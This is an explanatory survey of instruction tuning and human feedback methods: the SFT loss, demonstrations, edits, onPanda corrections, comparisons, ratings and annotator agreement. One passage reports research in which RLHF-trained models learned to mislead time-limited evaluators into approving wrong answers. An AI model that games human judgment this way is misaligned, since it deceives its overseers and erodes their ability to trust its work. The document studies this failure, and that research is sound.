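# Human feedback on model responses alongside instruction tuning: methods and costs

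## Instruction tuning and what it leaves unsettled in open-ended tasks

Instruction tuning turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. They also train on human feedback, in which people correct, compare, score or criticize the model's own responses. Developers used both methods to train assistants such as ChatGPT. Human feedback matters most in open-ended tasks (those with no single correct answer), such as writing a story, giving advice or brainstorming names for a shop.

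### From continuing text to answering

Every instruction-tuned assistant starts with pretraining. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes this stage as running the model over a huge body of human-written text and adjusting it until it predicts well which words follow a given prompt. The model makes these predictions in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model fresh from pretraining (a "base model") has learned a great deal of grammar and fact, but it does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with two more questions, about Germany and Italy, because it is extending a pattern. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

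Predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For that reason, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the pretraining objective "misaligned" in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The OpenAI paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback.

The first large instruction-tuning collections, of which FLAN and T0 are the best known, reused public datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and translation, and attached a plain-language instruction to each. For later collections, people were paid to write answers to the kinds of requests users send. Instruction tuning changes a model's behavior quickly. In an exercise from the RLHF Book, the student trains a base model of about one billion parameters on No Robots, a human-written set of roughly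 10,000 examples. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers concisely and then stops.

### The loss

The training step behind instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It minimizes a quantity called the loss, which *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) defines as a sum over the tokens of the example answer. For one example whose answer has *T* tokens, the loss is:

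$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \cdots - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the example answer, and *y*ₜ is the answer's token at position *t*. π with subscript θ is the policy, meaning the model as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside it. The loss for one example is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, with the sign flipped. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore raises the probability of the example answer, pushing hardest on tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

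The loss uses logarithms because a product of many small probabilities would become too small for a computer to represent, and because sums are easier to differentiate, as the RLHF Book's *Course Prereqs* page explains. The loss is otherwise the one used in pretraining. The main change is that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users ask.

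### What imitation leaves out

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the example's own tokens. Suppose an example answer includes the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. At "opened", the model gives 0.6 to the right word and 0.4 to a harmless synonym. At "1932", it gives 0.6 to the right year and 0.4 to a wrong one. Both positions add the same amount to the loss, about 0.51, although a reader would object only to the wrong year. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the objective for summarization models because it does not distinguish inventing facts from choosing a different synonym. The paper adds that the objective also rewards the model for imitating the bad demonstrations (example answers written by people) in the dataset along with the good ones.

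A related problem is that the SFT data never includes the model's own mistakes. During training, the model always predicts the next token from the preceding part of someone else's good answer. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including any errors. Stiennon and colleagues list this mismatch among the causes of poor output.

When a question has many good answers, SFT treats the one in the dataset as the target, and the others get no credit. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every question may have a vast number of correct answers and that the learner needs to produce only one. Under that assumption, it proves that maximizing likelihood, which is what SFT does, can fail to learn even in simple situations. This is because maximizing likelihood means matching how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers, and describing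 that choice can take far more information than describing which answers are correct. The paper also gives a different learning rule that succeeds where likelihood fails. Since that rule still learns from demonstrations alone, the problem is more with the loss than with the data. The proven failures are in constructed cases, and SFT does work for many purposes.

Practitioners most often say that SFT is limited by the annotators, who are paid to write the answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes annotators whose writing varied a good deal in quality, so the model learned the weak answers as well as the strong ones. It concludes that the writing ability of the best annotators caps what SFT can reach. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue more generally that a learner that sees only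 a fixed set of recorded behavior has trouble improving beyond it. According to the RLHF Book, large sets of model-written answers now work better than human-written ones on most tasks, so imitation is often limited by another model's ability instead of an annotator's.

### Is judging easier than writing?

The case for feedback rests on the idea that people can recognize a better answer than they could write. In a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says it is "far easier to judge than to generate". *Llama 2* compares this to art, where most people cannot paint well but can tell a good painting from a bad one.

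Stiennon and colleagues supplied early evidence that training on human comparisons can make a model's outputs better than the demonstrations it learned from. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, first by imitating the posters' own summaries and then from people's comparisons of pairs of summaries. Annotators preferred the output of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Longer summaries account for some of this difference, but adjusting for length lowered the feedback models' scores by only about 5 points. The demonstrations were offhand summaries by forum users, which are easier to beat than professional writing.

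*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea a testable definition. A model has a "generation-verification gap" if, for some *N*, the response it picks as best from *N* of its own attempts is better on average than a single response. In the experiment, two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote stories and chose among them by comparing every pair, while a stronger model, GPT-5.2, measured quality. The chosen stories beat single attempts even at *N* = 2, and the advantage grew with *N* and was larger for the bigger model. This is a fairly weak form of the claim, since it shows only that a model can sort its own output better than chance. But the comparisons were good enough to train on, since human readers preferred stories from the smaller model trained on its own comparisons to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

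How much easier it is to judge work than to produce it depends on the task. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had industry professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, while judging a single comparison took more than an hour. Judging took much less time than doing the work, but it was still difficult, and two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

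Human judgment fails more seriously when flaws are hard to spot in the time available. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known correct answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to raise a score that stands in for human judgment.) Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more often correct, but people approved of their answers more often. The evaluators' error rate on programming rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The share of wrong answers they accepted as right rose by 18.3 percentage points on programming and 24.1 on reading. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the programming score was based on passing the two simplest tests rather than on human judgment itself.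 Careful reviewers with several hours would have done better, but most paid annotation doesn't allow that much time, and training that rewards approval will reinforce the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

People judging responses also need to know what to look for. In a small study within *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators compared pairs of responses using written lists of criteria. They picked the right response 92% of the time with lists written by people and 61% of the time with lists written by a model. Models also have trouble judging matters of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of subjective writing and found an average accuracy of 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Those were 2025 models, but the result is a reason not to assume that judging is always easier than writing.

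### The comparison with FLAN and T0

The InstructGPT paper provided the evidence that made feedback standard practice. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, using about a million examples for each. They compared both with InstructGPT, which had learned from demonstrations and then from rankings of its own responses. On prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, annotators preferred InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79% of comparisons with the T0 model (both ±4 points).

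They give two reasons. First, public datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets rarely cover the range of things that real users ask for.

Human feedback accounts for only part of InstructGPT's margin over the FLAN and T0 models. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a GPT-3 model on annotators' demonstrations alone, using about 13,000 prompts. InstructGPT had a win rate of 73% against that model, meaning that the judge preferred InstructGPT's response on 73% of prompts. The FLAN model's win rate against it was 30% and the T0 model's was 27%. The demonstration model therefore beat models trained on a million examples with less suitable prompts by about as much as InstructGPT beat it, which suggests that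 demonstrations and feedback contributed roughly equally. The test also favored InstructGPT a little, because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts.

### Tasks that a program can check

The 2022 split between gradable and open-ended tasks has since become a split in training methods. Where a program can check the answer, developers now use verifiable rewards: the model attempts the task, the program returns a pass or a fail, and reinforcement learning makes passing attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checks: algebra software or a proof checker for mathematics, test suites for code, a database lookup for factual answers, and the winner for games. No annotator has to judge the response, and there is no reward model trained to imitate an annotator that the model could exploit. The check can still be weak, as when a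 test suite passes a wrong program.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that an open-ended request can have several valid answers, and that a response can satisfy one part of the request while missing another. A single pass or fail grade cannot express this. An automatic score does not solve the problem either. ROUGE, long used for summarization, compares a summary with a human-written reference, but Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on human comparisons to those from a model trained to raise ROUGE.

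In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment against a program. Real requests mix these. A program that passes its tests can still be unreadable, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics a developer may want to reward style or brevity as well as correctness. According to a 2025 usage study by Chatterji and colleagues, cited by Motwani and colleagues, 56.4% of language model use involves open-ended generation, so more than half of use still requires someone to judge the response. The figure is close to the 57% from 2022, but this is partly luck because the categories differ.

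### Kinds of feedback

People can express that judgment in several forms, which differ in how much effort they take and how much information they give the model. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons, keeps ratings as secondary data, and makes little use of the richer forms because they are harder to collect.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What the model receives in training |
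|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes an answer to the prompt | A text to imitate, token by token |
| Correction | Edits the model's response | The edited text to imitate, or a preference for it over the original |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two responses, or ranks several | Pairs with one response marked as chosen and one as rejected |
| Rating | Scores one response, for example from 1 to 5 | A number for the whole response |
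| Critique | Writes what is wrong and how to fix it | Text that guides a revised response |
| Marked passage | Highlights good or bad parts of a response | A label for particular words or sentences |
| Rubric | Writes the criteria for a good response | A score built up from the separate criteria |
| User signal | Clicks thumbs up or thumbs down while using the product | One bit for the whole response |

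## Answers that people write or correct

People can give a model text to imitate by writing an answer from scratch (a demonstration) or by editing the model's own draft (a correction).

### Collecting demonstrations

The first step is to choose prompts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI needed people to write some, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to write tasks of any kind, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts for the uses that customers had described when applying for access. Customers later tried an early model trained on demonstrations, and the team added some of their prompts. The team removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from each user.

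The team hired about 40 contractors after a test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The team looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own judgments and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the writing. The contractors then had to work out what each user wanted, skip prompts that were very unclear, and put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the team put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, so the criteria for training and testing were somewhat different.

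The training set has 12,725 prompts but is less varied than that number suggests. Annotators wrote 11,295 of them, and the team made several prompts from a single instruction by varying the worked examples that came with it. The answers are short, with a median length of 18 tokens for annotators' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

Hugging Face's *No Robots*, released in 2023, is an open dataset on the same scale, with 9,500 human-written examples for training and 500 for testing. It copies InstructGPT's mix of tasks almost exactly. For example, open-ended generation makes up 45.6% of the prompts in both No Robots and OpenAI's published breakdown. That breakdown describes the prompts OpenAI used for comparisons, which came mostly from customers, so No Robots may be closer to real use than InstructGPT's own demonstrations were. Hugging Face left the parts of the documentation about the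 annotators and their process blank, so it is hard to judge how carefully anyone reviewed the answers.

Review and filtering matter a good deal. *Llama 2* reports that results improved notably when Meta set aside millions of examples from outside sources and used a much smaller set that it commissioned, stopping at 27,540 demonstrations. Meta also found that model quality varied markedly with the annotation vendor that supplied the data, which is a reason to check samples from each vendor before paying for more.

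The last step is SFT, which raises the probability of each written answer. It is hard to know when to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes over their data. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse, but people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving. One likely reason is that the loss measures only the probability of the held-out answer, even when other answers are just as good, so somebody has to read the output to judge its quality.

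### How many demonstrations are enough?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made a case that 1,000 demonstrations might be enough. They trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly that many, with no feedback on its responses. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing instruction collection. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10 and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. They wrote their own answers in a consistent tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

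On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not raise scores, but filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. GPT-3.5 graded the answers in those tests. It is weak by later standards and may have missed real differences.

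Zhou and colleagues explained the result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning only teaches it which format to use with people.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with checkable answers. They trained several families of models on growing amounts of data and sorted the mistakes. Errors of format mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, but errors of reasoning kept falling as the data grew. Accuracy *P* followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

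$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant *b* depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 4, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.19. Each further gain therefore takes more examples than the last, but accuracy keeps improving past a thousand examples.

They also trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the math copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24%. This raises a problem for the original evidence, which consisted of preferences between responses, because a model can win such comparisons on style alone.

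Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides meant different things by the hypothesis, and offer a definition that covers both. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

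*T* is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and *P* with subscript θ is a program that can use those weights. The length covers everything that adaptation adds, such as a prompt, changed weights, or training examples with the code to train on them. The hypothesis is then that pretraining makes *C* small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the paper builds short programs of each type and treats their lengths as upper limits.

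For some of the math, translation and instruction-following tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But a model fresh from pretraining typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best available score. So Zhou and colleagues were right that a small amount of data can improve a model a lot, though their critics were also right that the last part of the improvement takes much more.

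For open-ended tasks, about a thousand good examples can teach a strong base model to respond like an assistant, but they leave gaps. LIMA had no dialogues in its training data, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. Once a model responds like an assistant, writing examples for the tasks it still does badly seems better than collecting more of the same.

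### Editing the model's draft

Zhou and colleagues admit that writing even a thousand careful answers is laborious. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), from a Chinese AI company, calls it "unrealistic and uneconomical" to expect annotators always to write high-quality responses on tasks that need expertise or creativity. Baichuan's annotators instead rank several model responses and rewrite the best one only if it falls short. An editor can keep whatever is good in the draft, so correcting a decent draft should be cheaper than writing an answer from scratch.

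*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large NVIDIA project in which one group of annotators wrote feedback on responses and another group used that feedback to edit the responses. The researchers left out responses that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because they had nothing to fix, and those that most found unhelpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. That left 14,461 edited responses.

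A corrected answer gives the model a text to imitate and also forms a preference pair with the original draft, with the edit as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators pick the better of two responses and may then improve it. This gives a ranking of three responses, with the edit first, the response they picked second, and the one they rejected last.

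Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that a draft translation and its edited version form a preference pair that is reliable "by construction", because the editor set out to improve the draft. Someone comparing two plausible translations may find it hard to say which is better. They trained a translation model on edits of machine translations and scored it with an automatic quality measure that runs to 100. For English to Russian, the model scored 93.6 when it imitated the edits and 72.9 when it trained only on the preference pairs. Training on the pairs after imitating the edits raised the score by less than a point, to 94.4. Training on pairs makes the edit more likely relative to the draft, but it can leave both unlikely, so the model still needs to imitate the edits first. Editors also left 57% of the Russian drafts unchanged, so those drafts gave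 no pairs.

Edits don't always improve a response. Early in the NVIDIA project, some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting is easier than writing. When other annotators redid the work properly, the average length barely changed. Wang and colleagues kept both versions and used them as preference pairs of good and bad edits. They also needed these pairs because a model they had trained to edit responses often just copied the draft. Human editors leave most of a draft unchanged, so copying it already gives a low loss on most tokens.

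### Correcting at the first wrong token

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that changes how annotators edit responses. The annotator reads up to the first wrong token and clicks on it, and the tool lists the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point. The annotator picks one, or types a replacement if none fits. The tool then deletes everything after the correction, the model continues from there, and the annotator reads on to the next error. In one example, the annotator changes "triangles" to "shapes" in an image description. The model rewrites the rest of the description, and the annotator then corrects a parallelogram to a trapezoid in the new text.

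The tool saves every version. The last one becomes an example for SFT, and the earlier ones serve as rejected responses in preference pairs. A rejected version typically matches the final one up to a correction and differs from there on, so the pair also shows the point where the response went wrong.

Yang and colleagues at the AI company StepFun compared onPanda with two common annotation methods. In post-editing, the annotator edits the model's draft by hand until it is good enough for SFT. In four-way ranking, the annotator ranks four responses and notes whether the best is good enough. Three annotators worked through 21 image-description prompts, and the order of the methods rotated so that nobody saw the same prompt twice.

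| | onPanda | Post-editing | Four-way ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 330 s | 681 s | 336 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 516 s | 711 s | 684 s |
| Win rate against the other two methods | 66.7% | 54.8% | 28.6% |
| Prompts with an answer good enough for SFT | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 7.43 | 0.95 | 6 |

By median time, onPanda is twice as fast as post-editing and no faster than ranking. Its mean time, which matters more for a budget, is about 25% lower than that of either method. Ranking has a high mean because reading four long responses to a hard prompt can take a very long time. On almost half of the prompts, annotators still had no usable answer after ranking.

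Ranking four responses always gives six pairs. Post-editing gives one pair, or none if the draft needs no edits, as happened once here. Based on mean times, onPanda produced about 0.86 pairs per minute and ranking about 0.53. Pairs from different methods may not be equally useful, because several onPanda pairs can share one final answer and much of their text, while ranking compares four separate attempts.

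The win rates are based on GPT-5.5's judgments. Human evaluators compared only onPanda and post-editing, and they preferred onPanda's answer in 54.8% of pairs. With so few prompts, that is close to an even split.

The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Each method ran on a different annotation platform, so differences between the platforms, such as screen layout, could account for some of the time saved. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the gain comes from the method itself. A model that makes an error early in a response often repeats it. A post-editor has to find every repetition, while an onPanda annotator fixes the first error and the model's continuation usually keeps the correction. This advantage depends on errors being sparse. In StepFun's production use, annotators typed only 0.9% of the tokens in accepted responses and picked another 2.1% from the list. With a model that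 is poor at the task, annotators would have to stop every few words and would lose much of the advantage.

### Skill, style and unfamiliar text

All of these methods depend on what the annotator can write or notice. Meta's researchers compared 180 handwritten answers with samples from the model trained on such answers and found that the samples were often competitive. At that point, a model gains little from more demonstrations by the same people, and Meta moved its effort to comparisons. Correction gets further because it starts from the model's best work, but editors can fix only the errors they recognize. Editors also disagree about where the errors are. When four annotators used onPanda on the same responses, any two of them made their first correction at the same token only 31% of the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since a sentence can often be repaired in more than one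 place.

Annotators also differ in style, such as how long, formal or cautious their answers are, and SFT teaches the model all of these styles. Zhou and colleagues found in early experiments that a consistent format generally improved the model. Baichuan instead added a description of the style to the prompt, so that the model would learn to associate each style with its description.

Finally, people write text that the model would not have produced. Yang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. The model's own responses scored 1.17, onPanda's 1.18 and post-edited ones 1.60. The average loss per token was about three times as high for post-edited responses as for the model's own.

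Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that a model is less likely to lose old abilities when it trains on its own outputs than when it is trained through SFT on someone else's. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran similar experiments and attributed much of the forgetting to training settings. In one experiment, a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the model at each step) and smaller batches lowered SFT's score on the new task by about 1 point but preserved 9 points on older tasks. They mostly used tasks with checkable answers, so the results could differ for open-ended writing. It is therefore unclear how much onPanda gains by staying close to the model's own text, and Yang and colleagues have not yet trained a model on onPanda's corrections.

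## How people compare, rank and rate responses

Most human preference data comes from annotators who read responses from one or more models and record which is better, or how good each one is, without writing answers of their own. A comparison may produce only a number, rather than a corrected text that anyone can check, so the value of the data depends heavily on how the developer collected it.

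### From a prompt to a preference pair

The developer first samples the responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI drew between four and nine for each prompt, mostly from models trained only on demonstrations. In the *Preference Data* chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert explains that developers prefer responses from the model they are about to train, or from a closely related one. Each model has its own writing patterns, so judgments about one model's patterns apply less well to another's. NVIDIA was building datasets for anyone to use, so it paired responses from two different sources.

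Ouyang and colleagues had annotators view one response at a time, rate its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On a second screen, annotators saw all the responses together and ranked them from best to worst.

Guidelines define what makes one response better than another. InstructGPT's final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but annotators could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

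*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA turned such judgments into training data. Three to five annotators independently compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero, but annotators could mark both responses as too bad to compare. The team kept the three labels closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result.

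Suppose four annotators give −2, 1, 2 and 2. The closest three labels are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2, so response 2 becomes the chosen response and response 1 the rejected one. The team discarded any task whose closest three labels spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of tasks. Labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 fail this test because the closest three span four points. Of the remaining tasks, 22% gave no pair because their average rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs.

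### What each format records

| Format | What the annotator records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | The better of two responses | How much better it is |
| Graded preference with a tie | A step from "A much better" to "B much better", with a middle | Whether either response is good |
| Graded preference without a tie | The same, with no middle step | Whether the annotator really had a preference |
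| Ranking of *K* responses | An order from best to worst | The size of the gaps |
| Separate ratings | A score for each response | The order of responses with equal scores |

Developers disagree about whether to allow ties. Wang and colleagues removed the tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. OpenAI encouraged ties between similar responses, then dropped the tied pairs before training. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, found that annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group, which suggests that some of them were missing real differences. But annotators with no preference have to guess when ties aren't allowed, so forcing a choice works best when several people label each pair and their guesses can cancel out.

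Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, but that information goes unused. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal for training. For *Command A* (2025), Cohere evaluated its models on a five-point scale and found that counting the points separately did not change which models were preferred, although the finer scale made annotators more confident in their answers. Using preference strength in training helps a little. When Wang and colleagues gave stronger preferences more weight, their reward model's score rose from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

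Two people may also describe the same difference in quality differently, one as "much better" and the other as "slightly better". *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much they would pay for the better response, because annotators are often unsure how to put a number on quality. Money is a more familiar unit, though what people would pay also depends on how much they have.

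### Pairs from a ranking

A ranking of *K* responses contains a comparison for every possible pair:

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. An annotator who compared every pair of the nine separately would read 72 responses instead of nine. The 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model could yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before removing ties.

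The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses provide less information than 36 separate judgments. If an annotator ranks A above B, B above C and C above D, the other three comparisons follow. With nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbors determine the other 28. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent binary choices could carry 36. All the pairs also come from one person reading one prompt, so if that person misunderstands the request, many of the pairs may be wrong together.

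When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response could appear in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted (learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch.

### HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Companies publish little about their preference data. Lambert calls NVIDIA's HelpSteer series the largest recent release of human preferences, and its papers describe unusually well how the data was collected.

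*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from about 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI. The annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated every response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. The team removed most prompts containing code, because the annotators were not programmers.

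To measure agreement, the team used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

*D*-observed is the average squared gap between two annotators' scores for the same response. *D*-chance is the gap expected if their scores were paired at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For helpfulness, kappa began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest labels for each response. It reached 0.791 after the team dropped the responses that annotators still disagreed on. In total, the team and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

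Part of that rise is automatic, since discarding the labels that disagree makes the rest agree more. Agreement on the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference rose from 0.489 to 0.878 in much the same way. The final figures show that the published labels are consistent, but the earlier figures are a better guide to how much people agreed.

HelpSteer2 has only 10,681 prompts with two responses each, but a Llama 3 reward model trained on it scored 88.8 on RewardBench. The same base model scored 73.9 when trained on HH-RLHF, a much larger set of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Careful annotation was probably not the only reason for the difference, because HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger models.

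*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) switched to comparisons and specialist annotators. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labeled 40,476 pairs. They needed a relevant degree to judge science, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in languages other than English. They could search the web but not use a language model, and they justified each choice in a sentence or two.

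By then, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, so the team used two harder tests. A reward model trained on the multilingual data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, up from the previous best of 70.1%. One trained on the English data scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, up from 64.3%. Training on all the data, which combined annotators with different habits, lowered the scores to 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench.

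The guidelines also shaped what the reward models learned. NVIDIA asked its programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgments picked the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Those judgments may be useful to a developer who wants readable code, but they are much less reliable than running the program for checking correctness.

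### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators rated two responses and then compared them, so the data show directly how well the two formats agree. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated closely with the strength of the preference (0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). But when both responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons pick up differences that a five-point scale misses. The correlation probably overstates the agreement, since the annotators had just given their ratings and the team had already removed outlying labels.

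In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 people rate responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same responses in pairs. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs.

Most of those mismatches between ratings and comparisons are mild. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the formats picked opposite winners in only 14%. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, their ratings and comparisons agree about 63% of the time, so ordinary disagreement between people could explain most of the gap between formats.

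Annotators seem to agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Annotators used the rating scale very differently. One gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of items, and another did so for 81%.

Ratings work well for training reward models. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of responses to HelpSteer2's prompts. A model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best model trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7. Training on the ratings first and then the comparisons gave 93.7. These differences are small, and a team that already has an annotator reading two responses can collect both ratings and a comparison with little extra reading.

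### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training annotators, who had taken a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired only to evaluate the model, agreed 77.3% of the time without having taken the test, so the screening does not seem to explain the agreement.

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better and that every annotator independently picks it with probability *p*. Two annotators then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 72.6% agreement implies that *p* is about 0.84. The majority of three annotators would be right about 93% of the time, which is a reason to buy several labels per pair, as NVIDIA did.

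The calculation fails if neither response is better and people simply want different things, because more votes then identify the most common taste and hide the others. Asking the same person twice can help separate noise from differences in taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal details and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called a response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but differences in values between people cannot explain why a person reverses their own choice. Much of the disagreement is therefore noise, especially when the responses are close.

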